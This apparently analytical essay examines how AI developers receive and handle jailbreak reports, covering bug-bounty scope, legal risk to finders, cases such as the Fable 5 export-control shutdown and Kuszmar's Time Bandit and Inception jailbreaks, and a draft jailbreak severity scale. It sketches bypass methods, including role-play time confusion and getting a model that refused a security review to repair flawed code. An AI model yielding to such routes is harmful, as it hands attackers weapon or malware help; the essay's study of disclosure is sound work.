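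The experiment by Peng and colleagues partly supports this reply, but it didn't include attackers who adapted to the new defence, so Google may be right that a lasting solution takes years. A temporary one can still be worth having, and the company needs examples of jailbreaks to build it. Google's argument is a better reason not to pay for each jailbreak as a separate bug than not to have a proper place to report them.

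Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason fails for the jailbreaks that matter most, such as those that could help someone make a chemical weapon, because the possible victims are outside the session. It is sound for a jailbreak that produces a rude poem, and it would be persuasive in ordinary security, where a user who can damage only their own session is hardly an attacker.

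Google (2023) had earlier drawn a more useful line. Its rules excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was already available online. A company could keep that rule and still accept the rare jailbreak that provides something new. (How to measure that difference is a question about severity.)

Users of Google's chatbot can instead click a thumbs-down button and mark an answer as offensive, unsafe or a harmful action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and got no acknowledgement or way to follow the report. They also found a form for illegal content, with a notice that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither the button nor the form has a place to describe a method. If the student's phrasing works on hundreds of questions, the student can use the button to flag the answers one by one but can't explain what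 connects them. Google might be able to find the pattern by studying many flagged conversations, but a finder who already knows it should be able to describe it.

### Two flaws that got ordinary treatment

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 could start producing passages from its training data, including personal details, when asked to repeat a word many times. They told OpenAI privately and published their findings after the company fixed the flaw. This is the normal sequence in software security, though this flaw was in a model's behaviour rather than in code.

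A more recent case involved Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 to make it harder to steal data through prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how the security company Check Point found a gap in ChatGPT's web page preview feature that let an attacker send a user's conversation to an outside server. Check Point reported the gap, OpenAI fixed it on September 18, and the details became public about seven weeks later, in early November.

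Both flaws exposed private data and could harm someone other than the user. A security team already knows how to assess such flaws, because it can check whether data leaks, make a change and check again. But when a jailbreak produces harmful text, the user gets what they asked for and nobody has been hurt yet. Someone has to decide whether the text is accurate and dangerous, which may require a biologist rather than a programmer.

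The Lockdown Mode gap was also easier to fix than most jailbreaks because it was in ordinary application code. The GPT-3.5 flaw was not in application code, and stopping one way of extracting memorised text probably doesn't remove that text from the model, so OpenAI may have blocked the method without removing its cause. The flaw was still reported privately, fixed and made public, so the difficulty of a complete repair can't be the only reason companies treat jailbreaks differently.

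Some of the people who found the GPT-3.5 flaw later joined a group of more than 30 researchers who called for a better way to report AI flaws. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, the group said people were reporting many other flaws in problematic ways. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre, called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West".

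### Too many inboxes

Longpre and others have since built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for sending one report to several organisations. Before designing it, the team compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, as summarised in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The systems differed in which problems they accepted, how they classified them, how many questions they asked, and whether they allowed anonymous reports or later publication. Some did not collect information that recipients need for triage (deciding which reports are real and urgent).

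Even experienced researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw, partly because one developer may have several inboxes for different kinds of report. A report to one company also doesn't alert the others. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a transferable flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling out forms. The student with five affected chatbots would have less to do, but would still need to write several versions of the same report and agree to different conditions for each.

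A report can also run into problems after it arrives. OpenAI says its safety and security teams may pass submissions between the two bounties depending on "scope and ownership", which sensibly spares finders from having to understand the company's internal structure. But many jailbreaks aren't clearly one team's responsibility. A security team can repair application code, but it may not control the model's training, the safety classifiers or the system prompt. Piao and colleagues offer what they call "a provocative simplification", that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports while data scientists receive the AI ones. They suggest that researchers study which departments handle the reports, because outsiders don't know.

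Triage also takes time because many reports, such as screenshots of mild swearing, aren't worth acting on. Piao and colleagues think this is why some companies exclude jailbreaks unless they lead to a conventional security breach, such as running an attacker's code on the company's computers. The rule saves work, but it also excludes jailbreaks that give accurate instructions for a weapon.

### Legal risk to the finder

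Looking for a jailbreak usually means asking for things the developer's terms of use forbid, so a finder may lose their account before finishing the tests. Reporting the jailbreak also means admitting to the violation. Longpre says some people keep flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution.

A safe harbour is meant to remove this fear. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But a safe harbour normally protects only research that follows the policy, and it isn't clear how it applies if the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Under Anthropic's version, the company alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith. It promises not to take legal action but doesn't promise to leave the finder's account open. Finders must also wait for written confirmation before they tell anyone about a security flaw, with no deadline after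 which they may publish without it.

Most finders are probably more likely to be banned than sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't cite a case of a developer suing somebody over a jailbreak. Still, an independent researcher without a lawyer can't easily judge a small risk of a very expensive dispute, so the cautious choice is to say nothing.

A company's permission wouldn't be enough for some material. Zhu and colleagues point to sexual images of children, which may be illegal to possess whatever the person's intentions. Someone who finds that a jailbreak produces such images can't safely save them as evidence or attach them to a report. The 12 systems generally gave no guidance on this. FLARE-AI includes a question about such images in its first step and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the material.

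### Developers' fear of being sued

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may leave reports unanswered because they fear liability. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." Somebody harmed by an attack could use an internal assessment that called the jailbreak dangerous to argue that the company knew about it and failed to take reasonable care.

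But the finder still has a copy of the email, and a court might be less forgiving of a company that ignored a warning than of one that tried to fix the problem. A company has the most reason to stay silent when it doubts that it can fix the flaw, because a detailed record would then show that it understood the danger and kept the product available.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, as evidence that developers worry about lawsuits. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and withdrew its support after public criticism. This shows that the company cared about liability, but not that it ignored reports for that reason. OpenAI also pays people to send it biological jailbreaks, which creates the kind of record it would supposedly want to avoid. An unanswered email is weak evidence of a legal strategy, because an overworked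 safety team or an inbox with no clear owner would also leave reports unanswered.

### Findings that seem too familiar to report

Some finders never contact the developer because they think they have nothing new to report. Owiredu-Ashley jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the ADVERSA experiment. He kept the successful prompts out of the paper but did not notify any of the companies before publishing. He reasoned that the framing techniques were already widely known and that he had identified "no novel technical vulnerability".

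Bug bounties usually pay only for flaws that are new to the company. Anthropic's security programme pays only for the first report of a flaw, and Google's 2023 rules excluded problems the company already knew about. Developers have certainly heard that people disguise harmful requests as research or training exercises, so under these rules it is reasonable not to pay for a report of that technique.

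But a developer can know about a technique without knowing which prompts still work on the current model. A successful jailbreak conversation gives the developer an example from which to generate training data, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. A developer could also have checked Owiredu-Ashley's three first-turn successes very quickly. Old techniques remain useful to attackers too, as FAR.AI found with Grok 4.5.

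## Does the response depend on who found the flaw?

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that he says produced step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon told Anthropic about a way to make Fable 5 find flaws in software. Anthropic considered the finding minor but announced a new safety classifier within three weeks. Comparisons like this are the main reason to think developers respond more to a finder's influence than to the danger a flaw poses.

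This comparison is limited because the two reports went to different companies and the US government intervened in only one case. Influence can also mean a large audience, contacts inside the company, a commercial relationship or access to senior officials, and these may not have the same effect. Responses also vary: a finder may get a reply but no fix, or the company may fix the flaw without saying so.

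### The launch and shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the US government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

Pliny the Liberator posted the disputed screenshots shortly after the launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents. Anthropic examined the answers and said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them and that the others contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and reported no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous material.

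Another model could plausibly have written some of the answers, because requests that the classifiers block go to Opus 4.8, and a screenshot may not show which model replied. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account. Pliny's large audience probably helped bring about a quick examination and a public reply. Anthropic announced no fix, though little needed fixing if it described the answers correctly.

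OpenAI banned Pliny's account and later gave Pliny contract work. Pliny's fame may have helped, but a developer also has good reason to hire someone who keeps breaking its models.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 with privileged access and reported progress towards a universal jailbreak. A complete universal jailbreak would have been far more serious than anything Pliny or Amazon showed. On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had found one yet and that expert researchers were still trying. The shutdown instead followed Amazon's narrower finding.

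Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Amazon did. Its researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 in the days after the model's release, and the company promptly told Anthropic what they had found. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models.

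Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Sources familiar with Amazon said he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models in a letter.

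The controls required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. In a public statement, it objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

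Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Politico reported that by June 18 the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

On June 26, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the classifier is probably not the only reason access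 returned. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Was Amazon's finding dangerous?

The officials based their case on Fable 5's underlying model, which it shares with Mythos 5. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from some very powerful hacking abilities. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed how to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said other companies' models didn't pose this kind of threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

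Officials also disliked how Anthropic handled the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company was "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

Anthropic responded by testing whether weaker models could do the same. It reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do so too, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

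The company had also asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security to review Amazon's report. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Her account, which Kahn (2026) summarises in *‘Fix this code’*, makes the technique sound very ordinary. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review it for security problems but produced repairs when they asked for them. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts for testing those repairs.

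A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. Moussouris acknowledged this, but argued that defenders need to ask these questions and have more to gain than attackers. In her view, getting a model to repair code and test the result "is not a guardrail bypass".

She reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, which is a reason for some caution, but many of her colleagues agreed with her. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The letter said that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

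That goes further than Anthropic, which says Mythos 5 is better at these tasks than any other model. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. The officials therefore had good reason to worry about the capabilities behind the safeguards, but the question is whether Amazon's technique gave access to them.

Anthropic's comparison is convincing for the results in the report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, an attacker gains almost nothing by getting it from Fable 5. But the comparison doesn't show what else the technique might have let Fable 5 do, because finding known flaws is fairly easy. A better test would apply the technique to hard targets, such as well-protected software with undiscovered flaws, and compare Fable 5's results with those of Opus 4.8 and an unguarded Mythos 5. Anthropic says the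 technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account doesn't describe a test like this.

Anthropic still has the better argument about severity, since nobody has published evidence that the technique gave an attacker anything new. The officials' complaint about the company's attitude is harder to assess because Anthropic had at most three days between Amazon's report and the order.

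### Why the government reacted so strongly

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute over the company's Pentagon contract, in which Anthropic wanted to rule out using its models for domestic mass surveillance and for controlling autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given a US business before.

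Another dispute concerned access to the earlier Mythos model. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

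If that is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to do something that some of them already wanted to do. The same finding about another company's model might have led only to an email. This makes the episode weaker evidence that the finder's identity matters, because the developer's identity may have mattered as much as Amazon's.

The reviewer's identity seems to have mattered as well, though it has no bearing on whether the technique was dangerous. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". It apparently didn't help that Chris Krebs had vouched for her analysis, since President Trump had fired him as head of the government's cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election. Willison quotes another report from the time, in which a source suggested that the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix".

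Jassy clearly influenced the government, but it is less clear what Amazon's influence achieved with Anthropic. Anthropic apparently had an outside expert read the report within days. Amazon probably got this much more attention than most finders because of its standing and the quality of its report. But there is no public account of Anthropic starting on a fix before the order, and the classifier came after the government had taken the product off the market.

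### Kuszmar's reports

David Kuszmar's case is useful because he reported the same flaw to the same company by more than one route. According to SC Media, he discovered the flaw, a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak he called Time Bandit, in November 2024. It is a role-play and gradual escalation jailbreak that confuses the model about which historical period the conversation is set in. The security news site BleepingComputer used it to get instructions and code for malware.

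heise online's *ChatGPT* describes his attempts to report it, drawing on BleepingComputer's account. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that runs its bug bounty. US authorities, including the FBI, showed no interest. BleepingComputer then tried to contact OpenAI with him, also without success. He finally took the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the long-established go-between for software flaws, which did get through.

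CERT/CC notified OpenAI of the flaw on December 16, 2024, and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, on January 30, 2025. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak several times and noticed that ChatGPT would delete their prompt for breaking the rules and then answer it anyway. OpenAI thanked Kuszmar in a statement, and the note says the company had mitigated the flaw, but the jailbreak reportedly still worked when the note came out.

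CERT/CC normally waits 45 days before publishing, so the same gap between the two dates doesn't measure how long OpenAI needed for a fix.

Neither the flaw nor Kuszmar's reputation changed between November and December, but CERT/CC got an answer from OpenAI where he had not. This is fairly good evidence that an institution's backing helps a report reach the right people. It doesn't isolate the effect of influence, though, because CERT/CC had also confirmed that the jailbreak worked and could set a publication date. BleepingComputer's failed attempt suggests that a journalist's interest alone wasn't enough.

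CERT/CC's backing helped less with Kuszmar's next report, which described a second role-play jailbreak, Inception. Inception worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers it and another jailbreak that Jacob Liddle found. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the document on April 25.

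According to the note, various companies had provided statements and changed their services, but its list of seven vendors includes a statement from only one, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek called Inception "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. Some of the other six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X) may have replied informally or fixed the problem without replying.

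Low severity may explain some of the silence. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low on their own, though it thought their success across so many services increased the risk. A safety team that received such a report about role-play in 2025 could reasonably have had more urgent work.

On December 5, 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published an article, *Anthropic* (2026), saying that Anthropic wasn't answering a researcher's emails. According to the article, the researcher had reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked them "resolved". The article said that the researcher tried Inception again a few days before the company's stock market launch and found that the same prompts still worked.

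The article's opening account doesn't name the researcher, but he is almost certainly Kuszmar, because CERT/CC credits Inception to him. The article links to an essay in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and a summary by the news site AInauten attributes that essay to Kuszmar. The essay appeared in July, before the retest, so the first-hand source for the new claim is unclear. The Greek article carries the byline "newsbot", and Anthropic doesn't appear to have given its own account publicly.

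If the claim is accurate, it is embarrassing for Anthropic, because blocking an exact copy of a known prompt is the easiest fix available. But Anthropic had replaced its models several times since the first report, so an old fix may have worked in 2025 and then stopped working. The seriousness of the failure also depends on what Claude produced in the retest. A general account of how people make a petrol bomb would be a much smaller failure than usable instructions for a weapon.

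By then, Kuszmar had two CERT/CC notes and an essay in a respected magazine to his name. He had more public standing than most people who find jailbreaks, but he says he still got no reply.

### Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak by accident. In September 2025, he was working on a system for detecting AI agents that secretly act against their users, and he needed realistic examples of such agents. He noticed that the prompt he used to generate the examples could be turned into a universal jailbreak. It worked reliably on one model within about three hours, and over the next three days he confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models. The jailbreak combined techniques other researchers had already published.

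That month he began telling the companies where he could find a way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that his October email to SpaceXAI included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with the dangerous details of the chemical weapon blacked out. He sent it to the address that the company's bounty programme gives for problems with its models.

SpaceXAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's report without telling him. When he later tested the jailbreak on newer Grok models, they resisted it much better than the ones he had tried in autumn 2025. References to a new flag for biological risks often appeared in their visible reasoning just before they refused. He thinks the company may have fixed this particular jailbreak, but he has no confirmation. General improvements to the model's training would have had much the same effect.

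Any fix was narrow. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found that hundreds of other combinations of known techniques still worked on Grok 4.5. Even so, the case shows why a missing reply is weak evidence that a company did nothing. It is better evidence that the company has no working process for talking to people who find flaws. Without one, Barton-Cooper couldn't give the full prompt to the right team, learn whether the problem was fixed, or decide sensibly when to publish.

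### Ninety-four days of complaints to Anthropic

The most detailed complaint about a developer's silence comes from a GitHub user called AIM-Nelson, who reported a jailbreak to Anthropic on February 17, 2026, and went public after 94 days. In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, AIM-Nelson (2026) says the flaw caused several Claude models to produce forbidden material without being asked. This allegedly included sexual content about children and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

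AIM-Nelson contacted Anthropic through six channels, as well as eight US regulators and oversight bodies. The only messages from a person at Anthropic came on February 27, sixteen minutes apart, and both followed a template. The first treated the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions", and the second said that an unnamed security team would receive it. AIM-Nelson got no answer from the address that Anthropic's automated replies recommend for model safety problems. Three days after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, AIM-Nelson reported that the flaw was still there.

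The word "non-response" in the complaint's title slightly overstates this, because besides the two messages, HackerOne dismissed both reports that AIM-Nelson submitted there. It may have dismissed them as out of scope, since Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of their answers. The policy's three-day promise may not have applied either.

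AIM-Nelson published emails, platform replies and the HackerOne dismissals, but reserves the technical proof for Anthropic and official reviewers. That is sensible, since possessing some of the material could be a crime, but it means nobody else can tell whether the jailbreak was as serious as AIM-Nelson claims. The basic claim is plausible, since many of the known jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue also worked on Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the complaint publicly. An employee who had looked at the evidence and found it unconvincing might have sent much the same template reply.

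AIM-Nelson also complains that Anthropic never restricted the account used for the tests, despite repeated violations of its policies. If the violations were as serious as described, the lack of restrictions suggests that Anthropic's monitoring missed them or that nobody connected them with the report.

### Influence and the other explanations

The table sets these cases beside the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

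| Finder and developer | Evidence | Outside pressure | Reply | Known change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon to Anthropic | Written report | Export controls | Expert review, then work with the government | New classifier, 18 days after the order |
| Pliny to Anthropic | Public screenshots | Press coverage | Public denial | None announced |
| AIM-Nelson to Anthropic | Private reports | None with any visible effect | Two templates and two dismissals | None, according to the finder |
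| Kuszmar to OpenAI, directly | His own account of the flaw | A journalist's enquiry | Referral to Bugcrowd | None known |
| CERT/CC to OpenAI | Jailbreak reproduced by CERT/CC | Publication date | Thanks | Mitigation, reportedly incomplete |
| Barton-Cooper to SpaceXAI | Partly blacked-out screenshots | None | Automated | Later models resist it better, cause unknown |
| UK institute to OpenAI | Working attacks, found with special access | Tests by a government body | OpenAI reproduced the attacks | New mitigations |

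The severity of a flaw doesn't explain these responses well. The largest response followed a finding that the developer considered minor, while the most alarming claim in the table, about a chemical weapon, got an automated reply. Amazon and Barton-Cooper reported to different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who found the flaw, since SpaceXAI might have ignored Amazon too. But the same pattern appears among the reports to Anthropic, where AIM-Nelson's flaw got less attention than Amazon's, though it would have been more serious if it was real.

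The quality of the evidence explains more. CERT/CC and the UK institute could show a developer that an attack worked, and Amazon had documented its method, while Pliny offered screenshots. A busy team will naturally start with reports it can reproduce. However, weak evidence only justifies delaying a fix. A company that receives partly blacked-out screenshots of chemical weapon instructions can still email back to ask for the prompt.

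Some finders also have an existing relationship with the developer, which gives them influence that doesn't depend on fame. The UK institute tests models before their release, sometimes using harmful questions that the developer supplies, and it knows whom to contact. The developer has asked for the findings, has staff ready to handle them, and can make changes before the public gets the model. A stranger's report comes after launch, when a change might disrupt millions of users.

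Adam Gleave has experience with this because FAR.AI tests models before release and he has personal contacts at other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies listen to him but dispute how severe his findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. They also say they have needed personal contacts, which most researchers lack, to get findings to the right teams.

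Gleave is campaigning for a new reporting system, so he has a reason to emphasise the present one's failures. But FAR.AI depends on good relations with developers, which gives him a reason not to exaggerate. His testimony fits the other cases well. Their standing helped Amazon and CERT/CC get heard, but neither case shows that standing alone produced a fix.

Outside pressure has the clearest link to fixes, and it doesn't require an influential finder. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* describes a trend in which users got ChatGPT to make disturbing fake pictures. OpenAI said it had investigated the trend and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The users were unknown, but there were many of them, and OpenAI acted because their pictures had spread so widely. Pliny's screenshots also got plenty of publicity, but Anthropic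 announced no fix, perhaps because it could plausibly say that they contained nothing dangerous.

Who found the flaw probably does affect whether they get a reply, because a known sender with contacts is more likely to reach a person who can judge the report. It is much less certain that a finder's influence determines whether the flaw gets fixed, because the best-known example also involved a detailed report, a hostile government and a suspended product. Influential people can create outside pressure more easily than others, as Jassy did with two conversations. AIM-Nelson contacted eight official bodies and, as far as the public record shows, none of them acted.

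### What would settle the question

All these cases are public because somebody complained, published a note or made the news. We rarely hear about people who found a flaw and gave up after one unanswered email, or about companies that replied politely and fixed the problem. Participants in the private bounties may not be allowed to describe their experiences, good or bad.

This can make the public record badly misleading. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports from unknown finders and answers 900 of them, and one in fifty of the people it ignores complains in public. That makes two complaints. A company that receives only 100 such reports and ignores them all would also attract two complaints at the same rate. The public record would look the same for a company that answers 90% of unknown finders and one that answers none. The bias is different for influential finders, because a report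 from Amazon's chief executive makes the news whether the company handles it well or badly.

The closest thing to a natural experiment came when Pliny independently developed a jailbreak that resembled Barton-Cooper's and worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If both had reported privately to the same company at the same time, we could compare how it treated a celebrity and a little-known researcher. But Pliny published the jailbreak, and the two prompts differed in their details.

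To test this properly, researchers would send matched reports from known and unknown senders. They couldn't send the same jailbreak to a company twice, because the second report would be a duplicate and the first might already have led to a fix. They would need many jailbreaks of similar severity, and would randomly choose which to report under a well-known organisation's name. Staff could report the rest from personal accounts without mentioning their employer, so nobody would have to invent an identity. Every report would still go out immediately, which matters if the flaws are dangerous.

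The experiment could be fairly small if influence has a large effect. Suppose 80% of known senders and 40% of unknown ones get a reply from a person within two weeks. About 23 reports from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, the researchers would need almost 400 reports from each group. FAR.AI has already found enough universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for the smaller experiment.

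This experiment would measure replies better than fixes, because FAR.AI's jailbreaks share many building blocks, and fixing one might also block several others, including some from the other group. Sending dozens of reports would also take up the time of a safety team that may already be overworked. A developer could agree to the experiment in advance without knowing when it would happen, much as companies let their own security teams send staff fake phishing emails.

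Developers could provide useful evidence without running an experiment, because they already have the records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. To test the influence claim, these figures would have to separate reports from invited testers, commercial partners and strangers, and the people who grade severity shouldn't know who sent each report. Fix times should also be measured from the finder's first attempt to make contact. In the Time Bandit case, counting from CERT/CC's notice on December 16 would leave out the time Kuszmar had already spent trying to reach OpenAI.

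## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and by whom?

In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's finding was, and they had no agreed measure of severity to settle the argument. Anthropic says developers across the industry have no common standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have none for when to step in. A safety team also needs a measure for its own triage. If fifty reports arrive in a week and the team can work on five, it has to compare very different findings quickly, and the result shouldn't depend on who is on duty.

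### Why the software score doesn't fit

Software security has had a common measure of severity for about two decades, CVSS, which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how far an attack would expose data, alter it or disable a system. The security company Rapid7 lists Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in logging software, as a 10.

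These criteria don't measure most of what makes a jailbreak dangerous. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent exposes nobody's private data, alters no records and keeps running normally. Under the version of CVSS that gave Log4Shell its 10, a flaw that affects none of those three things scores 0.

New criteria alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a chatbot's answers vary. The same prompt may produce a correct procedure once and confident nonsense nine times, and graders may disagree about which answers are correct. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods often misinterpret answers and give inconsistent, subjective results. It proposes splitting a harmful question into weighted sub-questions, scoring the answer to each and combining the scores. This method judges more carefully whether a jailbreak succeeded, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker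 gains.

The harm also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers of access for security professionals. Someone with "Red Team Access" may use a model to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for an authorised test, but an ordinary user who gets the same code out of Fable 5 has jailbroken it.

Even for ordinary software, a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether criminals are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the public, according to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The article cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers facts such as whether a flaw is being exploited.

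Other severity labels have the same weakness. Markovic (2026) reports in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks* that an AI agent re-graded 75% of 9,967 cloud security findings labeled "high". About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the component in question.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The company is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models in defensive security. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

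| Axis | What the grader judges | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
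| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills. A jailbreak has a large capability gain if its output would help an expert hacker, and it is easy to weaponise if the user doesn't need to be good at prompting chatbots. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because if only an expert can tell which answers work, the attacker still needs the expertise that the chatbot was supposed to replace.

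The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding scores is reasonable if each point on an axis also multiplies the danger. Suppose every point multiplies it by $k$. A jailbreak with scores $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ on the four axes then has a danger proportional to

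$$k^g \times k^b \times k^w \times k^d = k^{\,g+b+w+d}$$

so the total is enough to rank it. This breaks down when the attacker gains nothing new. Such a jailbreak should count as harmless however easy or famous it is, but its other three scores could still add up to a high total. The draft therefore has a separate rule: if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

In all other cases the total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise but never lower. The grader may raise it for a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The grader may also raise it if the developer cannot fix the jailbreak quickly, or if an attacker could combine it with others. This rule prevents a developer from lowering the level when the total is embarrassing, but the developer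 can still score the axes leniently.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is a CJS-4. A prompt that produces a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (inserting database commands into an input such as a web form) is a CJS-0, because the same demonstration appears in common tutorials.

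Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It gives the example of a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has announced no deadlines for lower levels, so someone who reports a jailbreak rated CJS-2 won't know when to expect a fix.

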